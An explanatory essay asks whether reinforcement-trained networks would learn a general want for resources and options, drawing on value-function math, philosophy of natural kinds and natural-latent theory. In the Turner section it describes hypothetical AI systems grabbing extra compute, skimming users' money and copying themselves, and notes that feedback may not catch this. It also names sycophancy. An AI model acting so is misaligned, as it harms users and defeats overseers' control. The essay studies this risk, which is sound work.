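# Would a trained network represent resources and options as general kinds?

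## What is the dispute about?

Money, tools, permissions and room to maneuver help with many goals. AI safety researchers disagree about what this means for neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers (their weights). Some expect a network trained by rewarding success to develop one broad want for resources and options, which would carry over to situations unlike any in training. Skeptics reply that "resources" is a human category whose members have little in common inside the network. In their view, training produces many separate wants, such as one for keys in mazes and another for large account balances, with no general want covering both.

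The difference would show when the network meets an unfamiliar resource. Suppose a network trained on mazes and trading tasks now runs jobs on a server where it can reserve extra computing time. If it had learned to seek resources in general, it would tend to reserve more than the job needs from the first day. If it had learned to seek only specific resources, it would have no particular tendency to seek computing time until having it had led to reward.

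### How value spreads from one situation to another

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026), a paper on the method's use in biology, describes it as a framework in which agents learn to make decisions by interacting with their environment, to collect as much reward as they can over time. A reward is a number that the designers attach to an outcome. For example, a maze game might give 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

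Rewards often come late. An agent might pick up a key and get no reward until a door opens twenty moves later. Many learners therefore contain a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from the present situation. After enough games, the prediction jumps as soon as the agent has the key.

The value function works from features, quantities that the network computes from its input and that vary with some property of that input. In the simplest case the prediction for a situation *s* is a weighted sum of features:

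$$V(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

Each φ is a feature and each *w* is the weight on it. After every move the learner compares its prediction with what happened. The error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next situation and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The learner then shifts each weight by αδφ(*s*), with α a small step size. Only features that were active in *s* have their weights moved, and this has a consequence for every other situation *t*:

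$$\Delta V(t) = \alpha\,\delta\,\sum_i \phi_i(s)\,\phi_i(t).$$

The prediction for *t* changes exactly as far as *t* and *s* have features in common.

Suppose a network makes predictions for two screens, a maze with a key in it and a bank screen with a healthy balance, and that the learning rate α is 0.1 and the prediction error is 1. If the network has only local features, each tied to one setting, it might have one for key pictures and one for balance figures. A reward in the maze then raises the maze prediction by 0.1 and leaves the bank prediction unchanged. If the network also has a shared feature that is active whenever something spendable is at hand in either setting, the same reward raises the maze prediction by 0.2 and the bank prediction by 0.1, although the learner has never earned anything at a bank. The dispute is almost entirely about whether training produces a shared feature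 like this.

Real networks learn their features during training, so the sum is only a guide. But the same arithmetic holds for a single small training step with the features replaced by the gradient, the list of how strongly each weight affects the prediction. Some systems also lack a separate value function. For example, engineers often train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to a prompt, scores them against one another and makes the better ones more probable. In such systems, "learned value" has to mean a learned tendency to choose one thing over another, and overlap between situations matters in the same way.

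Transfer occurs when value learned in one setting affects behavior in a setting outside training. It happens in current models, but unevenly. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment on the open language model GPT-OSS-20B, rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. The traits also improved in domains held out of training. The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

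### Four cases

Four examples illustrate what is meant by resources and options. One is the number of keys an agent holds in a maze game, shown as a few colored pixels. Another is a bank balance, written as a string of digits in a text. A third is a file permission, which lets a program read or change a file and may appear as a single letter in a directory listing. The last is a chess position in which one side's pieces can move freely. Nothing on the board marks this freedom, so a player has to work it out from where all the pieces stand.

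The key and the balance are resources in the strict sense that they can serve several goals, and using them for one either uses them up or makes them unavailable for others. The permission to read a file and a bishop's open diagonal belong under options, the set of outcomes that an agent can still bring about from its current position. Reading the file does not use up the permission, and the diagonal is not a stock of anything. The disputed general want would have to cover both resources and options. It would rest on a role-based category, whose members share what an agent can do with them but may look nothing alike.

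### Instrumental and intrinsic value

A thing has instrumental value to an agent if it leads to something else the agent wants, as a key does when it opens a door. It has intrinsic value if the agent values it even when it leads to nothing further. One way to try to tell the two apart is to remove the doors. An agent that values keys only instrumentally, and has the information that no doors remain, should ignore the keys. If it still makes detours to collect them and loses reward by doing so, it no longer values them just for opening doors. Researchers have run a similar test with keys and chests.

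A value function makes the distinction less clear, however. The agent first predicts high value for keys because they lead to the reward behind the door, but training stores only a weight on a feature, without the reason it is large. An agent that acts on stored predictions without looking ahead will pursue the key whether or not there is a door, until new experience lowers the weight. People can reasonably disagree about which kind of value such an agent has.

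The older claim about AI and power concerns instrumental value only. In this literature, "power" usually covers both resources and options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the thesis that power is a convergent instrumental goal, one useful for a wide range of final goals. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives a mathematical version of the claim. It defines power as, roughly, an agent's average ability to achieve goals, and shows that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make the best policies tend toward power. Both works address what serves an agent's goals, which is a separate question from what a network learns in training.

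### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had worked on those theorems, took up that further matter in 2024. He argued that people will train AI systems to finish tasks reliably with little supervision, and that this training strengthens whatever behavior finishes tasks. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training will repeatedly strengthen the actions that gain it. The contested premise is the last one, that the circuits training has strengthened (the parts of the network that compute these actions) may prioritize gaining power for the system's own sake and not just for the user's benefit. Turner gave the conclusion "a decent chance" in one version of the argument and called it "likely" in another.

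In the mild cases that Turner imagined, a system reserves a bit more computing time than it needs, "just in case," or skims some of the money it earns for its user into its own wallet. In a severe case, it copies itself to other machines in case something happens to the original. The system could do any of this without a long-term plot, and it might care about people in other respects. Turner also pointed out that ordinary feedback would have trouble catching this behavior, because a system that gains power temporarily to do its job takes the same actions during training as one that gains power for itself. Rewarding those actions could strengthen either motive.

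There is now decent support for the middle of this argument, the part about strengthening. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied traits that grow during training although the reward ignores them. A trait can be any property that a researcher is able to score in a prompt and its response. If the score of a given response stays fixed, the average level *T* of the trait changes in one training step by

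$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where *s* is the trait score of a response and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that response's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. A trait spreads if the responses that show it are also the ones that training makes more probable, whether or not the trait did anything to earn the reward.

Soubki and colleagues first checked this in an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They rewarded a hidden quality and gave some responses a trait that merely correlated with it. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. Then they trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with a user's hint, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model's answers. That tendency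 is a form of sycophancy, which Turner had offered as the present-day parallel for power-seeking.

But the equation holds for any trait anyone defines. A researcher could score responses for "gains power of some sort," and the equation would correctly account for the score's growth even if it came from four unrelated habits inside the network. So the result supports the claim that training will strengthen power-gaining behavior where that behavior correlates with reward, but it doesn't show what is being strengthened inside the network. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which sets out a related framework for why traits become more common, observes that qualitative arguments currently dominate this discussion, and Turner's is one of them.

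### Gwern's objection

The essayist Gwern replied that the supposed extra risk looked the same as the familiar instrumental one. An agent that faces widely varied tasks should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing time, even when it cannot name a use for them. Like insurance, the precaution is usually wasted but occasionally useful. Gwern added that every agent must at some level stop deliberating and act. Muscles "intrinsically desire" to fire when signalled, in Gwern's phrase, but the movement still serves a further purpose.

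According to another commenter, Turner answered that the system as a whole would seek power without any larger plan that called for it, and that the circuits are not little agents with desires. A third reader took this to describe a bias, in which the system seeks power too much because gaining it has worked so often.

Gwern's objection is right about most of the examples. A prudent agent in an uncertain world would acquire spare computing time, so observing an agent do this tells us very little about whether it values computing time intrinsically. The two accounts predict different behavior in a narrower set of cases, where the agent has good information that the resource will not help and would have to give something up to get it. A prudent agent would then stop acquiring the resource, while one that values it intrinsically may continue.

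### The skeptical reply

One can accept nearly all of Turner's premises and still reject the conclusion by asking what the word "power" refers to in them. Training rewarded specific acts, such as picking up a key, keeping a balance above zero, requesting write access to a folder, or putting a rook on an open file, rather than power as such. An observer would describe all of these as gaining power, but the network may not represent anything they have in common. If it doesn't, there is no single thing for the reward to strengthen, and the system would come out of training with a handful of local habits, each possibly quite strong, and no inclination to seek a new kind of resource.

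This position has no single canonical text. Gwern's comment is about the line between instrumental and intrinsic value, and Tarsney's doubt is about ranking options by power. Neither writer claims that networks lack a general feature for resources.

The reply gets some support from the view of learning behind Turner's own argument. Turner and Quintin Pope started a research program, shard theory, which treats an agent's values as a collection of influences shaped by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. In one account of the theory, a baby's liking for juice might become active only when the baby sees a familiar kind of bottle. Such values are local by default. But shard theorists expect most values to attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world rather than to raw sensations. If that model includes a concept of resources, a value could attach to it.

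There are also reasons training might favor a shared feature. In the worked example above, it gave the learner a head start at the bank, and a network that has to handle thousands of tasks could gain a lot from such head starts. More varied training may also favor a shared feature. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, supports the hypothesis that more diverse training makes a general strategy more likely to emerge. But the strategy in that model is reasoning about how to get reward, and a network that had learned to do this could treat keys and money purely as means. A mixed outcome is also possible, in which bank balances and computing credits share a feature but free-moving chess pieces are represented separately.

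### Three questions that people run together

Claims that a network "represents resources" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for another.

*Is the information decodable?* A researcher records the network's internal activity while it plays the maze game and trains a simple readout to recover the number of keys from that activity. If this works, the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it. The skeptic already expects four successful readouts, one for each of the four cases.

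To test whether the network uses one shared feature across settings, the researcher would train the readout on keys and apply it, unchanged, to bank balances and file permissions. Success would count against a purely local account, provided the settings share no superficial cue, such as a large number on the screen. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the readout might have missed a shared feature.

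*Does learned value depend on that feature?* To test this, researchers have to change the feature inside the network and see whether predicted reward or choices change with it. A language model could have a general concept of resources good enough to write an economics essay without having learned any tendency to acquire them. Conversely, an agent with separate local values for keys, money, permissions and open lines may pursue all four and look from the outside like an agent with one general want. Even a clear positive result would leave open whether the value is instrumental or intrinsic. Settling that requires a case in which the resource leads to no further reward.

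## Do keys, money, permissions and room to move share anything in the raw input?

A network receives keys, money, permissions and room to move only as numbers. The skeptic first points out that these numbers have little in common across the four.

In a maze game drawn on a screen, each pixel reaches the network as three numbers, for red, green and blue. A yellow key on a gray floor is a small patch where the red and green numbers are high and the blue number is low. Text instead goes through a tokenizer, a program that cuts it into short chunks (tokens) and passes on an index number for each. When a balance goes from 999 to 1,000, it grows by one, but every digit is now lower than 9. Permission to change a file usually appears as the letter *w* in a slot that would otherwise hold a hyphen.

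Programmers often present a chessboard to a network as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each type and color of piece, with a 1 wherever such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. At the start of a game, White's bishop on c1 can't move. If White advances the queen's pawn two squares, the bishop can reach five squares. Only two numbers in the input have changed, both in the grid for white pawns, and the bishop's grid is the same as before.

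If a network's features were just its raw inputs, the learning rule from the previous section would imply that the skeptic is right. A maze screen and a chess board use different input slots, so a reward in one would not change the prediction for the other.

Writing everything as text puts the four cases into one format but hardly helps. In the standard notation for chess positions, a digit counts empty squares in a row, so the 3 in a chess position and the 3 in "3 keys" share a token and nothing else. (Ordinary prose is a partial exception. People write that they "have" keys and "have" money, and a network trained on their writing gets some of the category from them. An agent that only plays mazes gets no such help.)

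The same input can also represent a resource in one setting and not in another. The yellow patch that depicts a key can appear in a maze with no doors, and the number 1,000 can appear in a column of debts.

### Money has no physical description either

Philosophers argued over a version of this problem long before anyone raised it about neural networks. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) argued against the view that every true theory in psychology or economics must eventually reduce to physics. The strict form of that view requires each category in economics to match a category in physics, and the match to be a law of nature.

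Fodor's counterexample was Gresham's law, the old claim that bad money drives out good, because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a check. A physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive," a long list joined by "or," and would have to include every form of money people could use, even those nobody has invented yet. Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a list matched a single category of physics.

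So far, this fits the skeptic's view very well. If the same argument applies to pixels and tokens instead of physics, no simple surface property picks out resources. The point about money that hasn't been invented yet is especially relevant, because the dispute is about what a network does with a resource it has never encountered, and a list of old cases can't settle that.

But Fodor was defending economics. He argued that if economists insisted on a separate category for each physical form of money, they would have no generalizations left and could only list what happens in each monetary system. He thought that high-level categories exist because of how the world is put together, and he explicitly rejected the idea that they exist because of how people observe it. This is close to the opposite of the claim that resources form a kind only for human observers. A skeptic who makes that claim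 can use Fodor's point that money takes many physical forms, but not his explanation of why high-level categories exist.

The skeptic needs a reason to class resources with another of Fodor's examples, the things that someone has moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Many things fit that description, but no science has laws about them. Resources would be different if something like Gresham's law applied to keys, balances, permissions and open diagonals all at once. Economists' generalizations about scarce goods cover money and perhaps keys, and the theorems about power described earlier cover the diagonals, since they concern positions with more options. It isn't obvious that either covers the whole set. Even a very good law would show only that the category is there to be learned. A network in a maze might not learn it, because it only has to reach the exit and doesn't need the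 category to state theories, as economists do.

### When does one case tell you about the next?

A category is projectible if finding a property in some of its members gives a reason to expect that property in the next one. Nelson Goodman showed that observations alone don't determine which categories are projectible. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds first examined after that date would be green under the first generalization and blue under the second.

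If a network has earned a thousand rewards with keys, those rewards fit "keys are valuable," "keys and bank balances are valuable," and "things one can spend are valuable" equally well.

W. V. Quine thought that animals are born with a sense of which things are alike. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says this sense is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. He adds that as a person matures, it shifts from immediate, animal similarity toward a remoter kind based on scientific hypotheses. A network has no such evolutionary history. Its initial standard of similarity comes from its design (many image networks, for instance, treat neighboring pixels as related), and training then changes it. If that standard can shift as Quine thought a person's does, a network could learn to treat a picture of a key and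 a string of digits as similar even though they start out far apart.

The skeptic's strongest argument comes from Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Jade is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of jade samples have all been green, and someone then learns from the records that every one was jadeite. "Jade is green" had seemed very well supported, but the samples gave no evidence about nephrite.

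Kim gives a short argument for this. If every F anyone has seen is G, each of them is also an instance of "everything that is F or H is G," whatever H is. If those instances supported the wider claim, they would also support its consequence that every H is G. One could then learn the color of nephrite, or of anything else, by looking at jadeite.

In its strongest form, the skeptical reply compares keys and bank balances to jadeite and nephrite, two different minerals that are both called jade. Rewards in mazes are evidence that keys are worth getting, just as green samples of jadeite are evidence that jadeite is green. A learner that used those rewards to raise its estimate of bank balances, merely because people have one word for both, would be reasoning badly, even if balances happened to be useful as well.

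No property is disjunctive in itself, though, and any property can be written with an "or." Emeralds can be described as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds," and nobody thinks this stops a green emerald from being evidence about the next one. Kim argues that the "or" is harmless here because the two groups are alike in the way that matters. For minerals, that means having the same microstructure, because microstructure explains so many of a mineral's other properties.

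A thing's worth to an agent depends on what the agent can do with it. The pixels don't explain that worth, because a blue key would open the door just as well. A key and a bank balance could be quite similar in what they let an agent do. By Kim's own standard, then, the skeptic has to show that resources differ in their roles and not just in how they look.

### How much follows from a shared role?

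Keys, money, permissions and room to move may share little in the raw input. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, discusses a similar case, "dormitivity," the property of having some other property that puts people to sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam both have it, though they are chemically different and work in different ways. If secobarbital turned out to cause cancer, that would be only a slight reason to suspect that diazepam does too. "Resource" might likewise cover whatever is useful, in which case we could learn nothing more about something from the fact that it is a resource.

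Block replies to Kim that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property one wants to predict. He argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that does a given job. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real thing that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. Selection, learning and deliberate design work within these limits and tend to make things with the same job alike. For example, pens differ widely in material and mechanism, but one can safely predict that the next pen won't dissolve in its own ink.

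Accidents of construction don't carry over in this way. American pilots in the unpressurized planes of the Second World War sometimes felt the pain of old dental work again when their sinuses expanded, but we shouldn't expect the same of a creature with a different nervous system. By contrast, the psychologist Roger Shepard found that the tendency to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between them. This held for pigeons seeing colors and people hearing Morse code, and Block would expect it in other evolved creatures too. Block concludes that the answer to whether something is a kind will almost always be "Yes and no, to various degrees" in the interesting cases.

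Among the four examples, predictions from keys to permissions look safer than predictions from keys to room to move, such as a bishop's open diagonal in chess. People designed locks, bank accounts and file permissions partly to let some people do a thing and keep others from doing it. Experience with keys is therefore a fair guide to some features of permissions, such as that lacking one will block an action and that it's worth getting one before the need is urgent. It is a poor guide to whether a permission gets used up, since in many games a key vanishes when the player uses it and a permission doesn't. Nobody designed the bishop's diagonal to control access to anything, and the next pawn move may close it.

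Godman (2014), in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It*, objects to replies like Block's that things grouped by function support predictions about that function but hardly any others. If a biologist classes two very different eyes as light receptors, few other generalizations may hold for both. Horses, by contrast, share an open-ended number of properties, many still undiscovered, which is why John Stuart Mill counted horses, but not white horses, as a real kind.

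The objection supports the skeptic somewhat. A network benefits from a category by using it to make predictions, so a category that supports only two or three predictions is worth learning only if the network needs it often. But learning to want resources and options in general doesn't require a category as rich as "horse." It requires only one prediction to carry over from one case to another, that having this sort of thing leads to more reward later, and even a category that supports few predictions could support that one.

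### Categories that people build around a goal

People group unlike things together when it is useful to do so. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied groupings such as things to take from one's home during a fire, which might include the children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. Ordinary categories follow properties that occur together in nature, so an animal with feathers probably flies and builds nests. The fire category cuts across such clusters, since the dog has far more in common with other animals than with the stereo. Psychologists later called such groupings "goal-derived categories", a term that also covers those people use often enough to remember.

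In one experiment, Barsalou gave 24 students fourteen sets of four items and asked them to name a category that covered each set. Eight sets came from goal-based categories, three came from ordinary ones such as fruit, and three were unrelated words. One goal-based set was moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half of the students read a short story before each set. The story for this set was about Roy, who had double-crossed the Mafia and couldn't stay in Las Vegas. It never named the category, which was ways to escape being killed by the Mafia.

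Students who read the stories rated the goal-based sets at 6.33 out of 7 for ease, against 4.29 for students who didn't. Their answers also agreed more, at 0.90 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 means that everyone named the same category. The ordinary categories were easy either way (6.83 with a story and 6.94 without). The unrelated sets stayed hard even with a story, so the stories didn't simply help people invent a category.

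Both groups saw the same items, so the difference came from knowing the goal. This fits the skeptic's view that the likeness isn't visible in the items. It also shows that people find the likeness readily once they know what the items are for. But these people already knew a good deal about Wyoming and the Mafia. The experiment shows people using knowledge of consequences to form a category, but it doesn't show how a learner would acquire that knowledge.

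Roy's category also serves a single goal, whereas a resource belongs to the categories for many goals. Cash would be on Roy's list and on the lists for the fire and a camping trip.

Barsalou points out that it would be distracting if every chair brought "emergency firewood" to mind. Such categories are better brought to mind only when a goal requires them. This suggests that a network might work out what helps with each task separately, and never form a lasting feature for resources in general, which could build up value. That objection is harder to answer than the one about pixels.

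Repetition can change this, at least in people. In then-unfinished work with Brian Ross, Barsalou tested whether people kept track of how many members of a category they had just seen. They did for ordinary categories, but at first not at all for goal-based ones. After a week of repeatedly using the goal-based categories, they did equally well with both. If frequent use makes such a category permanent, "something to spend" is a strong candidate, because so many tasks require it.

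Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, later drew the distinction more generally. They separate entity categories, whose members share many intrinsic features, from relational categories, whose members fit a certain structure of relations. A category can also be "role-governed" if its name refers to the part a thing plays in a larger system. *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* gives the example of a predator, since nothing can be a predator without prey. "Resource" is also role-governed, because a key is a resource only for an agent that can reach a door it fits.

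Room to move is harder to group with keys, money and permissions. The dissertation *Role-governed categorization* distinguishes categories of whole relational systems from categories of the roles within them. An open diagonal on a chessboard depends on the whole arrangement of pieces, and no single piece fills the role of "freedom." A network could therefore have one feature for things that fill the resource role and another for positions with room to move, without ever linking the two.

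### What a learner would have to see

The skeptic's argument needs more than dissimilar pixels, because networks easily learn categories whose members have dissimilar pixels. A black 7 on a white background and a white 7 on a black background differ at every pixel, but an image network trained on both kinds of picture can learn to classify both as 7.

The skeptic can reply that in this case somebody supplied the label. Nobody labels keys and balances as resources, and the network learns only from its reward. Reward connects the two because both tend to come before it, but standing one step from the exit also tends to come before reward. A feature that meant roughly "things are going well" would respond to all three, and it would give the agent no particular reason to collect anything.

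A stronger version of the argument is that resources are alike only in what they allow, which no single observation shows. The key's yellow patch looks the same whether or not the maze has doors, so anything a network computes from the patch alone must be the same in both mazes. To tell the mazes apart, the network needs the rest of the scene or a memory of earlier moves, as well as weights that reflect how keys and doors behave. But the network learns those weights from a great many observations, so the limits of any single observation matter less than what the whole collection contains.

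The collection would have to include actions together with their results. An agent learns little about keys from seeing doors open unless it also sees them stay shut when it has no key.

It would have to include different goals, too. Imagine a maze with a prize in each of two locked rooms, left and right, and a key that works once. Only one prize counts in each game, and it is worth 1. If the left prize counts in every training game, then holding the unused key is worth 1, and so is having used it to open the left room (leaving aside any discount for delay). The learner has no reason to represent the two situations differently. Now suppose that either prize may count, with equal chances, and that the game announces which one only after the agent's first few moves. The values at that point, before the announcement, are

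$$V(\text{unused key}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 1, \qquad V(\text{left room open}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12.$$

It is now useful to distinguish having an unused key from merely being close to a prize. The two differ only because the key still has a second use.

To learn that resources in the strict sense run out, the agent must sometimes use up the key and then find that it can't enter the other room. It can't learn about permissions and diagonals this way. For those, it has to compare what it could do before with what it can do after, so it may learn a different feature from the one it learned for keys and money.

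Finally, a single network has to meet several of these settings, and even then Goodman's problem remains. If a network is trained on mazes, trading and file systems, "a key, a balance or a writable file" fits every reward as well as "something that lets me do more" does. The two differ only over resources that training left out, such as computing time on a server, so the data can't force the network to learn the general feature. Economy of storage could still favor it, since a list of three thousand items takes much more space than a list of three. The general feature therefore gains an advantage as the settings multiply, provided that the world contains a compact common pattern for it to capture. Work on natural latents tries to establish this sort of thing mathematically.

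## What makes an abstraction natural, and do resources and options qualify?

A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is structured. If resources and options are natural abstractions, the skeptic is wrong to say they are a category only for human observers. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has come closest to working out a case for this. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he split his general hypothesis into three claims: that many kinds of minds converge on roughly the same abstractions, that these are mostly the ones people already use, and that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance.

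### What matters far away

Wentworth applied the idea to resources in 2020. Let *X* be the complete state of some part of the world. Many noisy, unobserved things lie between *X* and anything far away, and their noise wipes out most of the information about *X*. Distant parts of the world therefore depend on *X* only through some summary *f*(*X*). For example, the rest of a computer responds to whether a transistor is on or off, not to its exact voltage. A star's pull on other stars depends on its mass, momentum and position, not on the detailed motion of its plasma. So an agent whose goals concern distant things has a reason to control *f*(*X*) but no reason to control the rest of *X*, and this holds for a wide range of goals.

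"Far away" can also mean far in the future. Wentworth suggested that what an agent can do in the far future depends mainly on the resources it acquires, and hardly at all on its other present choices. His example was StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources to build units and buildings. Over a long stretch of play, a player can move units anywhere on the map, replace lost units, and tear down buildings and rebuild them elsewhere. All of this uses resources, so resources are the main limit on what the player can do in the long run. For the formal models used in reinforcement learning, he proposed that two states should have the same *f*(*X*) if they leave the same long-run actions open.

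Wentworth also remarked that people decide what to call a resource partly by whether it limits long-term action. That makes the argument partly true by definition, because whatever distant options depend on is likely to be called a resource. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a small summary is enough. A StarCraft position includes the location of every unit on the map, and he claims that a few stockpiles capture nearly everything that matters later. A learner with limited memory would benefit from keeping track of those stockpiles.

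But *f* is a different function in each world. In StarCraft it returns amounts of building material, and in a maze with locked doors it might return a number of keys. The argument supports expecting some compact summary in each world, but calling all of these summaries "resources" makes them sound like the same thing.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) made the idea precise in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, whose probabilistic models of the same environment make identical predictions about two observable parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂. The models may still contain different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities used to explain the observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone with Bob's concept could work out hers.

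Their answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ. *Mediation* means that Λ explains all the dependence between the two parts:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The unknown bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because once the bias is known, one roll tells nothing further about another. *Redundancy* means that either part alone is enough to recover Λ:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

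You can tell the color of a bicycle from many different small patches of a photograph of it, so the color is redundant across those patches. A latent variable is natural if it is redundant in this way and the parts of the system are independent given its value. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions to a good approximation. You can tell the temperature from any sizable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

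Real cases rarely fit exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the misfit in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only *X*₁ or only *X*₂.

The main theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. Given a value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can only be independent of itself if it doesn't vary. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's has just one value. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty left in Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy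 error.

Conversely, only natural latents come with this guarantee. *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and *X*₂, and so does *X*₂, so Bob could use either one as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that holds whatever Bob chooses, her latent must be a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

### Sixteen cells and a purse

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a process in which one part of the state almost certainly lasts for *T* steps while the rest mixes until it retains no information about its starting state. They expect the lasting part to be an approximate natural latent between the start and the end. StarCraft roughly fits this description, since stockpiles last while unit positions mix. This is easier to check in a much smaller game.

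An agent stands on a four-by-four grid with 0 to 3 coins in its purse. All 64 combinations of cell and coins are equally likely at the start. At each step the agent tries to move up, down, left or right at random, and stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. It spends nothing for *T* steps, and afterward each coin buys one item. *X*₁ is the starting cell and number of coins, and *X*₂ is the cell and number of coins after *T* steps.

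After one step, the cells the agent could be in depend entirely on where it started. After enough steps, it could be in any of the 16 cells, and starting points then differ only in how many items the agent can buy.

If the latent is the number of coins, redundancy holds exactly at every horizon, because either state alone determines that number. Mediation depends on the horizon. The starting cell carries 4 bits of information. Given that cell, the uncertainty about the next one is 2 bits from most cells and 1.5 from a corner, where half of the moves run into a wall, for an average of 1.875. The two states therefore share 4 − 1.875 = 2.125 bits about position, and the number of coins explains none of them. By step 20, the shared information about position has almost vanished.

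One could instead take the purse and the starting cell together as the latent. The pair mediates perfectly but fails redundancy, because the starting cell can't be inferred from the later state.

| Steps | Purse: mediation error (bits) | Purse: redundancy error | Purse and starting cell: mediation error | Purse and starting cell: redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.125 | 0 | 0 | 1.875 |
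| 10 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 3.94 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

At one step no exact natural latent exists, because the purse is the only thing that can be determined with certainty from either state alone, and it leaves 2.125 bits unexplained. At 20 steps the purse is effectively a natural latent.

Redundancy holds at every horizon, so if Bob's latent fully mediates, it must determine the coin count even in a one-step model. At one step he also needs a good deal of information about position, while at 20 steps he needs practically nothing beyond the coin count.

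The example gives less support for treating room to move as a natural abstraction. An agent in the middle of the grid can move in four directions and an agent in a corner in only two, but this advantage depends on the agent's current cell and is gone 20 steps later. Wentworth's argument supports treating options as natural abstractions when they last, such as those that come with savings or a standing permission. A bishop's open diagonal seems closer to the short-lived advantage of a central cell than to the lasting options a purse provides.

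Spending is also a problem, since resources are meant to be spent. Suppose an agent with any coins has a one-in-ten chance of having spent one by the end. The redundancy error for the starting purse then rises from 0 to about 0.36 bits. If the agent keeps spending for long enough, the purse ends up empty whatever it held at the start. So the coin count is natural only over a middle range of horizons, long enough that position no longer matters and short enough that the coins haven't been spent.

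### One resource in one world

All of this concerns the amount of one resource in one world. The skeptic can accept all of it, because the dispute is about whether a trained network would represent keys, money, permissions and room to move with a shared feature.

Let *X*₁ be a maze game and *X*₂ an unrelated banking game. The number of keys in the maze doesn't help predict the bank balance, so the two are independent. A natural latent between them would have to be recoverable from either game alone. By the step used in the proof, a quantity recoverable from each of two independent things can't vary, so the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information about either game. If one agent has seen only mazes and another only bank screens, the theorem doesn't apply, because it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the same observables.

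The case for a general feature is stronger when resources can be traded for each other. Suppose the agent in the grid can exchange coins for keys, or keys for coins, one for one, and does so at random. Information about the split between coins and keys is then lost, just as information about position was, but the total stays the same. The natural latent is therefore a common quantity, something like wealth. This is a decent reason to expect shared features for money, priced goods and rented computing time in a learner that sees them traded. It doesn't apply to a bishop's diagonal, which can't be traded for money.

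Without trade, the natural latent in a world with both coins and keys is the pair of counts. The theorem fixes this pair only up to relabeling. A network with one feature for coins and an unconnected one for keys has all the required information, and so does a network with some combined feature. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critique of Wentworth's program, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made the general point that the mathematics then available defined all the redundant information at once and didn't divide it into separate concepts, which is the division the skeptic's position is about.

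Treating whole worlds as the observables may get around this. In Wentworth's example of a tree species, the typical genome is a natural latent across the trees, because any moderate sample of them reveals it and the trees are roughly independent given it. Similarly, if the same sort of people designed a thousand training games and habitually included locks, prices and budgets, that habit would be a latent one could recover from any reasonable sample of the games. A network trained on them all might learn to look for the thing to save up in each new game. Wentworth and Lorell don't work out a case like this, and the argument would cover only games designed with the same habits.

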